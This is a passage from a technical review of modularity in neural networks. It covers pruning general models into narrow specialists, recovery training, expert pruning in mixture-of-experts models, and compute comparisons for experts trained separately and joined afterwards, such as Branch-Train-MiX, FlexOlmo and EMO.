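where the average covers examples of the skill to keep. If deleting a neuron raises the error from 0.50 to 0.53, its score is 0.03. A neuron whose deletion lowers the error by 0.03 gets the same score, so the method also tends to keep neurons that do harm.

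Michaud and colleagues compute the scores only once, before deleting the lowest-scoring neurons. If two neurons do the same job, both score close to zero, so the method may delete both. They say that their strategy is simple and that a more sophisticated one might separate skills better.

Measuring every score directly takes too long in a language model, so they estimate the scores there with attribution, as in attribution patching but applied to weights:

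estimated s = |sum of (gradient of the error for each weight) × (−weight)|.

If a neuron has two weights, 0.5 and −0.2, with gradients 0.1 and 0.3, the estimate is |−0.05 + 0.06| = 0.01. The estimate assumes that the error changes linearly as the weights shrink to zero. If the error is (w − 2)² and training has reached w = 2, the gradient and the estimate are both zero, although deleting the weight would raise the error by 4.

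Another option is to train the network further with a penalty that makes it easier to prune. The group lasso adds λR to the error, where

R = sum over groups of √(sum of squared weights in the group).

If one neuron has weights (3, 4) and another has weights (0.3, 0.4), the square roots of their summed squared weights are 5 and 0.5, so R is 5.5. The penalty shortens both weight vectors at the same rate, regardless of their length. Once it has shortened each by 0.5, the first neuron still has weights (2.7, 3.6), while the second has weights (0, 0) and can be removed. A penalty on squared weights would shrink both neurons by the same proportion, so neither would reach zero.

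### Two parities in one network

Michaud and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on six atomic tasks and two composite tasks to see whether pruning can separate two skills. One composite combined the first three atomic tasks, and the other the last three. The two groups of tasks shared no task bits, so a network could in principle have used separate neurons for each group.

They pruned the networks to keep the first composite and remove the second. Accuracy on the first fell quickly as neurons were pruned, but another 1,000 steps of training on it recovered much of the lost accuracy. They argue that this is too little training to learn the composite from scratch, so the mechanism must have partly survived the pruning.

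The researchers deleted as many neurons as they could while still being able to recover 98% accuracy on the first composite. A little training could then often restore some accuracy on the second. Some neurons had high ablation scores for most of the subtasks, including subtasks from both families.

Across networks with five widths and five random starts, the two skills were much more entangled in some networks than in others. Pruning to keep one skill permanently removed the other in some networks, while in others the two stayed mixed however hard the researchers pruned. So whether a skill can be isolated can depend on a network's random initial weights as well as on the tasks it learned.

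The group lasso made separation more reliable. After one of these networks was trained on the first composite for 10,000 steps with the penalty, it could be pruned more heavily, and the second composite could not be recovered at any level of pruning. However, those steps used 20 million samples of one skill and none of the other, so the result does not show that the network was modular beforehand. The same is true of the networks that Patil and colleagues pruned and retrained.

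### Even digits

Michaud and colleagues compared four ways of making a small network that recognises only the even digits in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The general network had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons and recognised all ten digits with 98.7% accuracy. They trained small networks from scratch, distilled others from the general network, pruned the general network with the group lasso, and pruned it using attribution scores and then gave it recovery training.

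For distillation, they divided the general network's scores by 20 before the softmax, which made its probabilities more even. If two digits have scores of 10 and 5, the first normally gets 148 times the probability of the second. After the division, it gets only 1.3 times as much, so the small network can learn from the general network's top answer and from the probabilities it gives the other digits.

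The comparison measured how many neurons and training examples each method needed to reach 97% accuracy. Both kinds of pruning beat distillation and training from scratch, by the widest margin when the final network was relatively large. With fewer than 25 hidden neurons, only heavy pruning reached 97% consistently. The group lasso penalty was very sensitive to its settings. It often worked best to prune quickly to the final size, accept a large loss of accuracy, and then train without the penalty.

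The example count excludes the examples used to train the general network. Michaud and colleagues also did not test the pruned networks on odd digits, so the experiment shows that a small network can keep the skill, but not that pruning removed other skills.

### Python from a general language model

They also studied a more realistic skill, predicting the next token in Python files. They deleted 50 to 95% of the MLP neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, a general language model, along with 50 to 90% of its residual stream dimensions. To delete a dimension, they removed every weight that reads from it or writes to it. They then trained the remaining network on Python files.

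Even light pruning raised the error quickly, but recovery training soon brought it down. Applying the group lasso before pruning made the model easier to prune but slightly raised the error, and it was less efficient overall than pruning first and then doing recovery training.

For comparison, Michaud and colleagues trained models of nine sizes from scratch and distilled others from a Llama model with 8 billion weights. The pruned models needed much less data than the models trained in either of these ways to reach a given error with a given number of weights. Michaud and colleagues describe this finding as tentative. They did not adjust the training settings to the size of each model, so none of the models is likely to have performed as well as it could. The runs from scratch also lasted only one to three days on a single graphics processor, and short runs favour a model that starts with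 useful weights.

### Deleting neurons at random

Right after pruning, the model that had lost its lowest-scoring parts did better than one that had lost random parts, but recovery training closed the gap. In one pair of runs, both models lost half their neurons and a fifth of their residual dimensions. After 5,365 steps, the model that had lost its lowest-scoring parts was back to the original error of about 1.3 nats, and the randomly pruned one was at 1.301.

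This is evidence against a localised Python module. Suppose that 300 of a model's 1,000 neurons carried out the Python skill. Deleting 500 neurons by a good score would spare all 300, while deleting 500 at random would destroy about half of them. The randomly pruned model would then have much more to relearn and should lag behind for a long time during recovery training. If the skill is spread thinly over all the neurons, any half is about as good a starting point as any other. *DRPruning* (2024) similarly reports that repeated pruning runs deleted different parts of a language model without a significant difference in error, and suggests that many parameters are interchangeable.

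The scores may instead have failed to find a module that exists. On a batch of Python files, attribution scores correlated with measured ablation scores at 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for residual dimensions (after taking logarithms), so the "targeted" choice of dimensions was close to random. *PALS* (2026) found that using gradients to decide how much to prune from each layer gave worse results than deciding at random. Recovery training may also have been long enough to rebuild a damaged module. A module could also be in the attention heads, which neither experiment deleted and where *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) claims to have localised some capabilities.

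Predicting Python is also far from a simple sub-function. Python files contain English comments, names and numbers, so most of what a language model has learned helps somewhat in predicting them. A model could have a small circuit for closing brackets without having a set of "Python neurons".

### When the choice does matter

Random pruning does much worse in models with larger parts. Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model has many parallel blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token through only a few of them. *Half the Experts, All the Code* (Jha, 2026) deleted half the experts in two such models, without recovery training, and measured the share of programming problems the models solved at the first attempt.

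| Experts kept | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 89.0% | 92.7% |
| Half, with the largest outputs when used | 89.6% | 76.2% |
| Half, with the most use by the router | 87.2% | 89.0% |
| Half, most specific to code | 20.1% | 64.0% |
| Half, at random | 31.1% | 9.1% |

Jha measured the first two criteria on a sample that was mostly code. With the better criterion, each model lost little or none of its ability on this benchmark, although Qwen lost 4.5 points on a second one. Most of the damage was to other abilities. Qwen's error on general chat rose from 1.65 to 2.49 nats, while its error on code rose by only 0.02. The damage was fairly specific, which would be hard to explain if every expert contributed equally to everything.

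However, the experts that matter for code do not form a code-specific module. Keeping the experts most specific to code worked worse than deleting experts at random in Qwen, and much worse than the best criterion in Gemma. Jha attributes this to discarding experts that contribute a lot on every kind of text, including code. When Jha kept only a quarter of Qwen's experts, the problems the model newly failed had relied on the deleted experts only slightly more than the problems it still solved. Jha concludes that heavy pruning hurts performance by reducing the model's general capacity, rather than by removing experts that particular problems need.

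These results also suggest that prediction error alone, which Michaud and colleagues used for Python, may not be enough to measure success. The randomly pruned Qwen model predicted code slightly better than the full model, with an error of 1.57 nats compared with 1.68, yet it solved only about a third as many problems. Each prediction in such a test follows correct text, so mistakes cannot build up as they can when the model writes by itself. Two pruned Llama models with the same error on Python files might therefore differ greatly in how well they write programs.

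### The data used for recovery

If it matters little which neurons survive, much of the final skill must come from recovery training. *ShortOPD* (2026) tested this by retraining the same compressed Qwen model on different mixtures of data. The model solved 48% of the problems on a programming benchmark when the mixture left out general instructions, but only 0.6% when it left out code. Any coding ability that survived compression was not usable until the model had trained on code again.

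The best way to train a pruned specialist may be to use data from beyond its own task, as in the parity result. *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (2026) compared recovery data from one domain with general data and with a mixture, and found that the general and mixed data gave better results even on tests from that domain. The differences were small, averaging about half a percentage point across all tests.

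Recovering quality after pruning takes far less data than the original training. *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts* (2026) cut translation models out of GPT-OSS-20B, an open mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI. After heavy pruning, training on 10,000 examples closed more than half of the gap in translation quality. Even with seven-eighths of the experts removed, the recovered model translated reasonably well, though clearly worse than the full model.

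### When the general model pays for itself

Michaud and colleagues recommend pruning for someone who already has a general model. If that model's cost counts too, the earlier condition, L/k + s + r < d, can be rearranged to give the number of narrow models that have to share it:

k > L / (d − s − r).

As before, L is the compute used to train the general model, s the compute for the search, r for recovery training, and d for training one narrow model directly. If s + r is at least as large as d, getting narrow models from the general model takes more total compute than training them directly, however many are needed.

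Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, give figures for L, r and d, but for general rather than narrow skills. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on 200 billion tokens, pruned half of it, and trained the rest on another 50 billion tokens. They compared the result with models of the same shape trained from scratch, either on the same 50 billion tokens or on all 250 billion. The table shows average percentage accuracy on eight benchmarks.

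| What the pruning removed | From scratch, 50 billion | Pruned | From scratch, 250 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers | 60.7 | 64.4 | 66.2 |
| Channels and MLP neurons (Minitron) | 59.9 | 66.3 | 67.5 |
| Single weights (Wanda) | 61.6 | 68.1 | 67.2 |

Pruning the general model always gives better results than training from scratch if the tokens used to train the general model are not counted. When those tokens are included, training from scratch does better than pruning layers or channels. Only pruning individual weights scattered through the network keeps an advantage, and the resulting models ran no faster than the original on the hardware Xu and colleagues used.

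A larger model uses more computation per token, so equal numbers of tokens do not mean equal computation. If we measure computation as billions of weights times billions of tokens, L is 8 × 200 = 1,600. The pruned model has about 4.5 billion weights, so r is 4.5 × 50 = 225, and training from scratch on 250 billion tokens takes 4.5 × 250 = 1,125. Producing a single pruned model therefore takes L + r = 1,825, which is 62% more than training from scratch.

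A model trained from scratch would need between 50 and 250 billion tokens to match the model that lost whole layers. If accuracy rises by the same amount with each doubling of the data, it would need about 150 billion, which makes d about 675. Ignoring the small amount of compute needed to choose what to delete, k must be more than 1,600 / (675 − 225) ≈ 3.6, so making four pruned models would be enough to justify training the general one. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that only a few pruned models are needed when each is half the size of the original.

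For simple functions such as the table of capitals, the number is much larger because d is tiny. Xu and colleagues also found that the advantage of starting from pruned weights shrinks as more of the model is pruned, and almost vanishes at about 81%. A module for one sub-function would be far smaller than the roughly 19% that remains.

Distillation requires similar work, except that the general model also has to run on the training examples. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) distinguishes a teacher that already exists, a teacher whose stored outputs help train many students, and a teacher trained for a single student, which it calls the worst case.

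For even digits, a small network trained from scratch can reach 97% accuracy as long as it has enough neurons, so building the general network for this purpose alone would be a waste. Parity is the opposite case. The 40 networks that trained only on the composite task used 80 billion samples between them without a single success. On the mixture, 13 runs failed for every 27 that succeeded. Even if each failed run used its full 2 billion samples and each successful one used 200 million, a success cost about

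0.2 + (13/27) × 2 ≈ 1.2 billion samples.

For that skill, broad training is worth its cost even if nobody uses the network for anything else.

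## Experts trained separately and joined afterwards

Developers can also choose the parts in advance, train each one on its own data, and join them at the end, instead of extracting a specialist from a general model. This avoids having to search for the parts, so it is the most direct test of whether separate training saves computation. Developers usually join the parts into a mixture of experts, the type of model from which Jha deleted experts.

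### One token through a mixture of experts

The experts in each layer replace its single MLP block. The router that chooses among them is a small matrix with one row per expert. Each expert's score is the dot product of its row with the token's vector.

Suppose a layer has four experts, the token's vector is (2, 1), and the router's rows are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, −2) and (−1, 1). The scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1. If each token uses two experts, the router keeps the two highest scores and applies the softmax function to them:

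weight of expert 1 = e² / (e² + e¹) = 0.73

weight of expert 2 = e¹ / (e² + e¹) = 0.27.

If these experts output (4, 0) and (0, 2), the layer adds 0.73 × (4, 0) + 0.27 × (0, 2) = (2.92, 0.54) to the residual stream. The layer does not run experts 3 and 4 for this token.

The layer stores four blocks but runs only two. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) cites a model with 17.5 billion weights, of which each token uses 0.85 billion. That model matched a dense model with 6.1 billion weights with less than a seventh of the compute. The reduction comes from not running most experts for each token, and does not require training them separately.

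### What jointly trained experts learn

Most mixtures train all their experts together, without assigning mathematics to one expert and French to another. The router learns whatever division lowers the prediction error. It only multiplies a token's vector by a matrix, so tokens with similar vectors get similar experts. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) confirmed this in five models. The experts therefore reflect how the model arranges its vectors, which may not match the way people divide subjects. When different models answered the same maths question, the experts they used overlapped by about 60%, no more than when the questions were entirely different.

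Training usually also includes a load-balancing penalty, which pushes the router to use all experts equally. Without it, the router might never choose some experts, and those experts would never learn. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove that a simplified version of the penalty makes the router ignore whatever the tokens in a batch have in common. In a small batch, that could include the subject of the text.

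Experts specialise cleanly on artificial data with well-defined clusters, according to *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026), but specialisation on real text is hard to measure.

### Branch-Train-MiX

In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) chose the training subjects themselves. They made three copies of Meta's Llama-2 7B and trained one on 201 billion tokens of mathematics, one on 210 billion tokens of code and one on 42 billion tokens of Wikipedia. In each layer, the MLP blocks of the three copies and the original model became four experts. The researchers averaged all the other weights, including those in the attention layers. They then trained the joined model, including its new router, on 80 billion tokens from all the sources.

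The copies specialised, but their training also affected other skills. Training on mathematics raised the score on school maths problems from 14.7% to 39.5%. It also raised the score on a programming benchmark from 12.8% to 25.0% and lowered the score on trivia questions from 58.5% to 37.1%.

The joined model averaged 47.9 across all benchmarks, compared with 40.7 for Llama-2 7B and 44.5 for a single dense model that continued training on the same data. Branch-Train-Merge, an earlier method that keeps the copies as separate models and averages their predictions, scored 43.4.

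Freezing the experts during the final stage made almost no difference, so that stage mainly trains the router and repairs the averaged weights. The router's choices did not match the researchers' labels for the experts. Without a load-balancing penalty, it relied heavily on the maths expert and hardly used the code expert. With the penalty, the code expert became the most used for both code and maths.

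### Processor time and arithmetic

When many processors train one model, they must exchange updates after every step, and they lose time waiting for each other. Separate copies don't need this exchange and can train at the same time on different machines. A failed processor stops only one copy. This reduces processor time and the time until the model is finished, but not the number of calculations.

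The most important comparison is with joint training from the same starting point. Sukhbaatar and colleagues made four identical copies of Llama's MLP blocks and trained them together as a mixture from the beginning.

| | Branch-Train-MiX | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 533 billion | 252 billion |
| GPU-days | 926 | 1,007 |
| Average score | 47.9 | 47.3 |

A separate copy uses 6.7 billion weights per token, and the joined model uses 11.1 billion. If we measure computation as billions of weights times billions of tokens, Branch-Train-MiX comes to 453 × 6.7 + 80 × 11.1 ≈ 3,900, and joint training to 252 × 11.1 ≈ 2,800. Separate training therefore did about 40% more arithmetic in 8% fewer GPU-days. It used the processors more efficiently but didn't reduce the computation needed to reach a given score. Sukhbaatar and colleagues used a simple implementation of the mixture,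 and a better one would shorten the joint run the most, because that run trains a mixture throughout.

### FlexOlmo

The last stage of Branch-Train-MiX needs all the data in one place. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), most of them at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), removed this requirement in *FlexOlmo*, so that organisations could contribute to a model without sharing their data.

They first train a public model with 7 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens of web text. Each data owner then builds a mixture of two experts, both copied from the public model's MLP blocks. One expert and the attention layers stay frozen, while the other expert trains on 50 billion tokens of the owner's data. Because every owner trains alongside the same frozen model, the owners' experts remain compatible with each other.

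Each owner also trains one row of the router. The row starts as the average embedding (a vector that summarises a text) of sample documents. Joining the experts only requires stacking these rows. During training, the router compares each new expert only with the public one, not with the other new experts, so Shi and colleagues subtract a constant from each new expert's score. The router then chooses a new expert over the public one only when its original score is higher by more than that constant.

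The full model has the public expert and seven others, for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit. It has 37 billion weights and uses 20 billion of them per token. On 31 tasks, it averaged 52.4, compared with 42.4 for the public model and 47.6 for Branch-Train-Merge.

A smaller version with four experts provides the best test of compute.

| Model | Average score on 24 tasks |
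|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 |
| Maths specialist alone | 42.5 |
| Branch-Train-MiX, with a final stage on public data only | 40.0 |
| Experts trained without the frozen partner | 38.8 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Joint training, same compute, half the data | 46.3 |
| Joint training, twice the compute, same data | 51.5 |

Separate training scored 1.5 points higher than joint training with equal compute. With equal data, joint training scored 3.7 points higher but used twice the compute. If the joint model's score rises by the same amount with each doubling of compute, it would need about 1.2 times as much to match FlexOlmo, so separate training saved somewhat less than a fifth. This rough estimate comes from a single comparison with only 100 questions per subtask. It also excludes the compute used to train the public model, which trained on twenty times as many tokens as each expert. When that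 is included, the saving is only a few per cent of the total.

In another test, Shi and colleagues started from a model trained on 4 trillion tokens and added experts for mathematics and code. The resulting mixture scored 52.8, compared with 49.8 for OLMo-2 7B, a dense model that continued from the same checkpoint with the same training compute. However, the mixture takes 2.5 times as much computation to run.

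An owner can withdraw data by deleting the expert trained on it. Deleting the news expert made the model worse at writing news and had little effect on other tasks, which is good evidence that the expert's effect is specific to news. It is weaker evidence that the expert is necessary, because the public model could already write news without it, scoring 76.0 compared with 80.7 for the full model.

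### Replacing one expert at a time

Freezing the attention layers works less well for post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and use tools. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) trained experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety, starting from a 7-billion-weight model. The tool-use expert scored 20.3 on its own task with the shared layers frozen, and 46.4 when training could also change the weights that convert tokens to vectors and back. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, required changes to attention as well. The skills were therefore not contained entirely in the MLP blocks, and the researchers had to average the altered shared weights afterwards.

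The joined model scored 49.1. Retraining one dense model on all the post-training data gave 47.8, and repeating an earlier stage of training as well gave 50.5. When Morrison and colleagues replaced the code expert with a better one, the code score rose by 16.5 points and no other category changed by more than 2 points.

Training experts separately can save a lot of compute when new domains arrive over time. Suppose four domains arrive one after another and each takes one unit of compute to train on. Retraining on everything each time takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 units, while training one new expert each time takes 4 units in total, plus a little for the router. If all four datasets are available at the start, a single joint run also takes about 4 units, so separate training saves no compute.

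Adding general data to an expert's training sometimes improved its performance in its own domain. The maths expert scored 33.6 on mathematics after fine-tuning on maths alone and 41.9 with general data mixed in, similar to the benefit of broad training for parity. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) found that models trained on mixtures are also easier to merge than models trained on one domain each.

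### Running a quarter of the experts

The experts in a mixture could also train jointly in a way that lets groups of them work alone. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) tried this in *EMO*, a model with 14 billion weights and 128 experts per layer, eight of which process each token.

During training, the router averages its probabilities over a whole document and selects a pool of experts for it, without using subject labels. It then chooses each token's experts only from that pool. The size of the pool varies at random so that the model learns to work with groups of different sizes. The load-balancing penalty is computed over many documents at once, which encourages different documents to use different experts without scattering the tokens of a single document.

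The researchers extract a group for a subject such as physics by running a few examples and keeping the experts that the router uses most. On two collections of exam questions, EMO's score fell by about 1 percentage point when they kept 25% of the experts, and by about 3 when they kept 12.5%. The score of a standard mixture with the same architecture and data fell by about 10 and 15 points, respectively.

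These losses are larger than they seem because guessing alone earns part of the score. On one of the collections, guessing among four answers gives 25% and the full EMO model scored 42.8%, so a loss of 3 points is about a sixth of its margin over guessing. A loss of 15 points would leave the standard mixture close to chance.

EMO's experts grouped tokens by subject, such as health, politics and film reviews, while the standard mixture's experts grouped them by word type, such as prepositions and definite articles. The full EMO model performed about as well as the standard one, though slightly worse on school maths problems (12.0% against 13.9%).

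Selecting a group saves memory, but each token still uses eight experts, so running the group takes about as much computation per token as running the full model. It doesn't save any training, because all the experts were trained together on 1 trillion tokens. Wang, Bhagia and Min also fine-tuned a group of 32 experts separately and put it back into the full model. The full model improved but did not perform as well as the fine-tuned group by itself. They call this test preliminary, but it comes close to isolating a part of a model, training it alone and returning it.

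### When modules need fewer examples

Separate modules could also save computation by learning from less data. A function of ten inputs, each with ten possible values, has 10 billion input combinations, and a network with no built-in assumptions about the function may need examples from a large share of them. If the function is a sum of ten smaller functions, each of one input, there are only 10 × 10 = 100 values to learn.

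Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024) turn this idea into a theorem in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*. They consider functions of the form

y(x) = [y₁(U₁x) + y₂(U₂x) + ... + yₖ(Uₖx)] / √k,

where each U reduces the full input x to a few numbers. In their model, the number of examples that an ordinary network needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For a modular network, it does not depend on the number of inputs at all.

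The result requires that the correct answer be a sum of parts, each depending on only a few combinations of the inputs, and that the network have the same structure. The proof also simplifies the network by treating its output as a linear function of its weights.

Ordinary training often misses this advantage because it does not find which inputs each module should read. On a task built from sine waves, a modular network that started from random weights did worse than an ordinary one. Boopathy and colleagues therefore first look for inputs to each module that let small weights fit the data, then train the whole network. This reduced the number of examples needed, although the number still grew with input size.

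The theorem does not cover the language models above. Their experts read the whole residual stream rather than a few numbers from it, and a router chooses among them. Boopathy and colleagues expect routing to bring similar benefits only to the extent that it gives each module a simpler input.

### When modules fail to specialise

In *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2023) asked what a module must receive to learn only one function. One of their simpler datasets has eight objects that differ in size, shape and colour, each with a unique position. The network must output some features that depend only on the object's properties, and a label unique to each object.

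Three suitable examples are enough to learn the part that depends on the properties. Three random examples are suitable 57% of the time, and four random examples include three suitable ones 91% of the time. Learning the unique labels takes all eight examples. A network that learned the two parts separately could therefore generalise on the property-dependent part after seeing half the objects.

Ordinary networks did not separate the two kinds of output. Jarvis and colleagues proved this for linear networks that start from small random weights. Giving each kind of output its own module was not enough, because the unique positions still influenced the module for the shared features. The modules specialised only when the researchers divided both inputs and outputs perfectly.

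A similar effect appeared in a nonlinear network that read three handwritten digits in a row. It had to name each digit and also identify the whole number, from 0 to 999, as one of a thousand separate labels. The network named the digits in new images much less accurately when both tasks shared their layers than when each task had its own.

Such a division is hard to achieve in natural data. Jarvis and colleagues give the example of a module for the colour red that is trained on many pictures of Ferraris. It may learn to rely on the Ferrari logo and then fail to find a red ball. Mathematics and code are even less separate, since the maths copy in Branch-Train-MiX also improved at programming.

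These language experts all cover whole domains and depend on a shared general model. Each FlexOlmo expert has about 4 billion weights, far more than a table of capitals would need. A developer might be able to separate the inputs and outputs of such a small function perfectly, but could then also train a small network on it directly, as the AdderBoard entrants did with addition.
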